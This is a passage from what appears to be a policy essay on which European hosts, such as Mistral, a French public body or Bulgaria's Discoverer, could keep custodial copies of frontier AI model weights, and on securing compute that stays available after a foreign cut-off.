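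Mistral is an obvious candidate if France is to be a European host. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained its trillion-weight model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Nvidia's setup for Kimi K3 uses 16 chips of that generation, so Mistral's machines could run about 250 copies of a model that size. Mistral also helps organisations run models on their own hardware, so it has many of the engineers a custodian would need. But Anthropic and OpenAI would be reluctant to give their weights to a competitor. A French public body might be more acceptable as custodian, with Mistral supplying only the machines.

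A small country can also be a host. In Bulgaria, Discoverer's single machine could run a compressed trillion-weight model for a small group of users. That is enough to keep a copy ready for a few ministries and hospitals, but not for the public.

China has more than enough computing power, but an American developer could hardly get permission to deposit its best model there.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. If so, buying machines would give some protection even before anyone deposited a model. But the machines must also be available after a cut-off, when everyone else who had lost access would be looking for computing power too. The custodian should have a contractual right to take over specific machines within a day or two. In normal times, their owner could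 rent them to customers who had agreed to leave at short notice.
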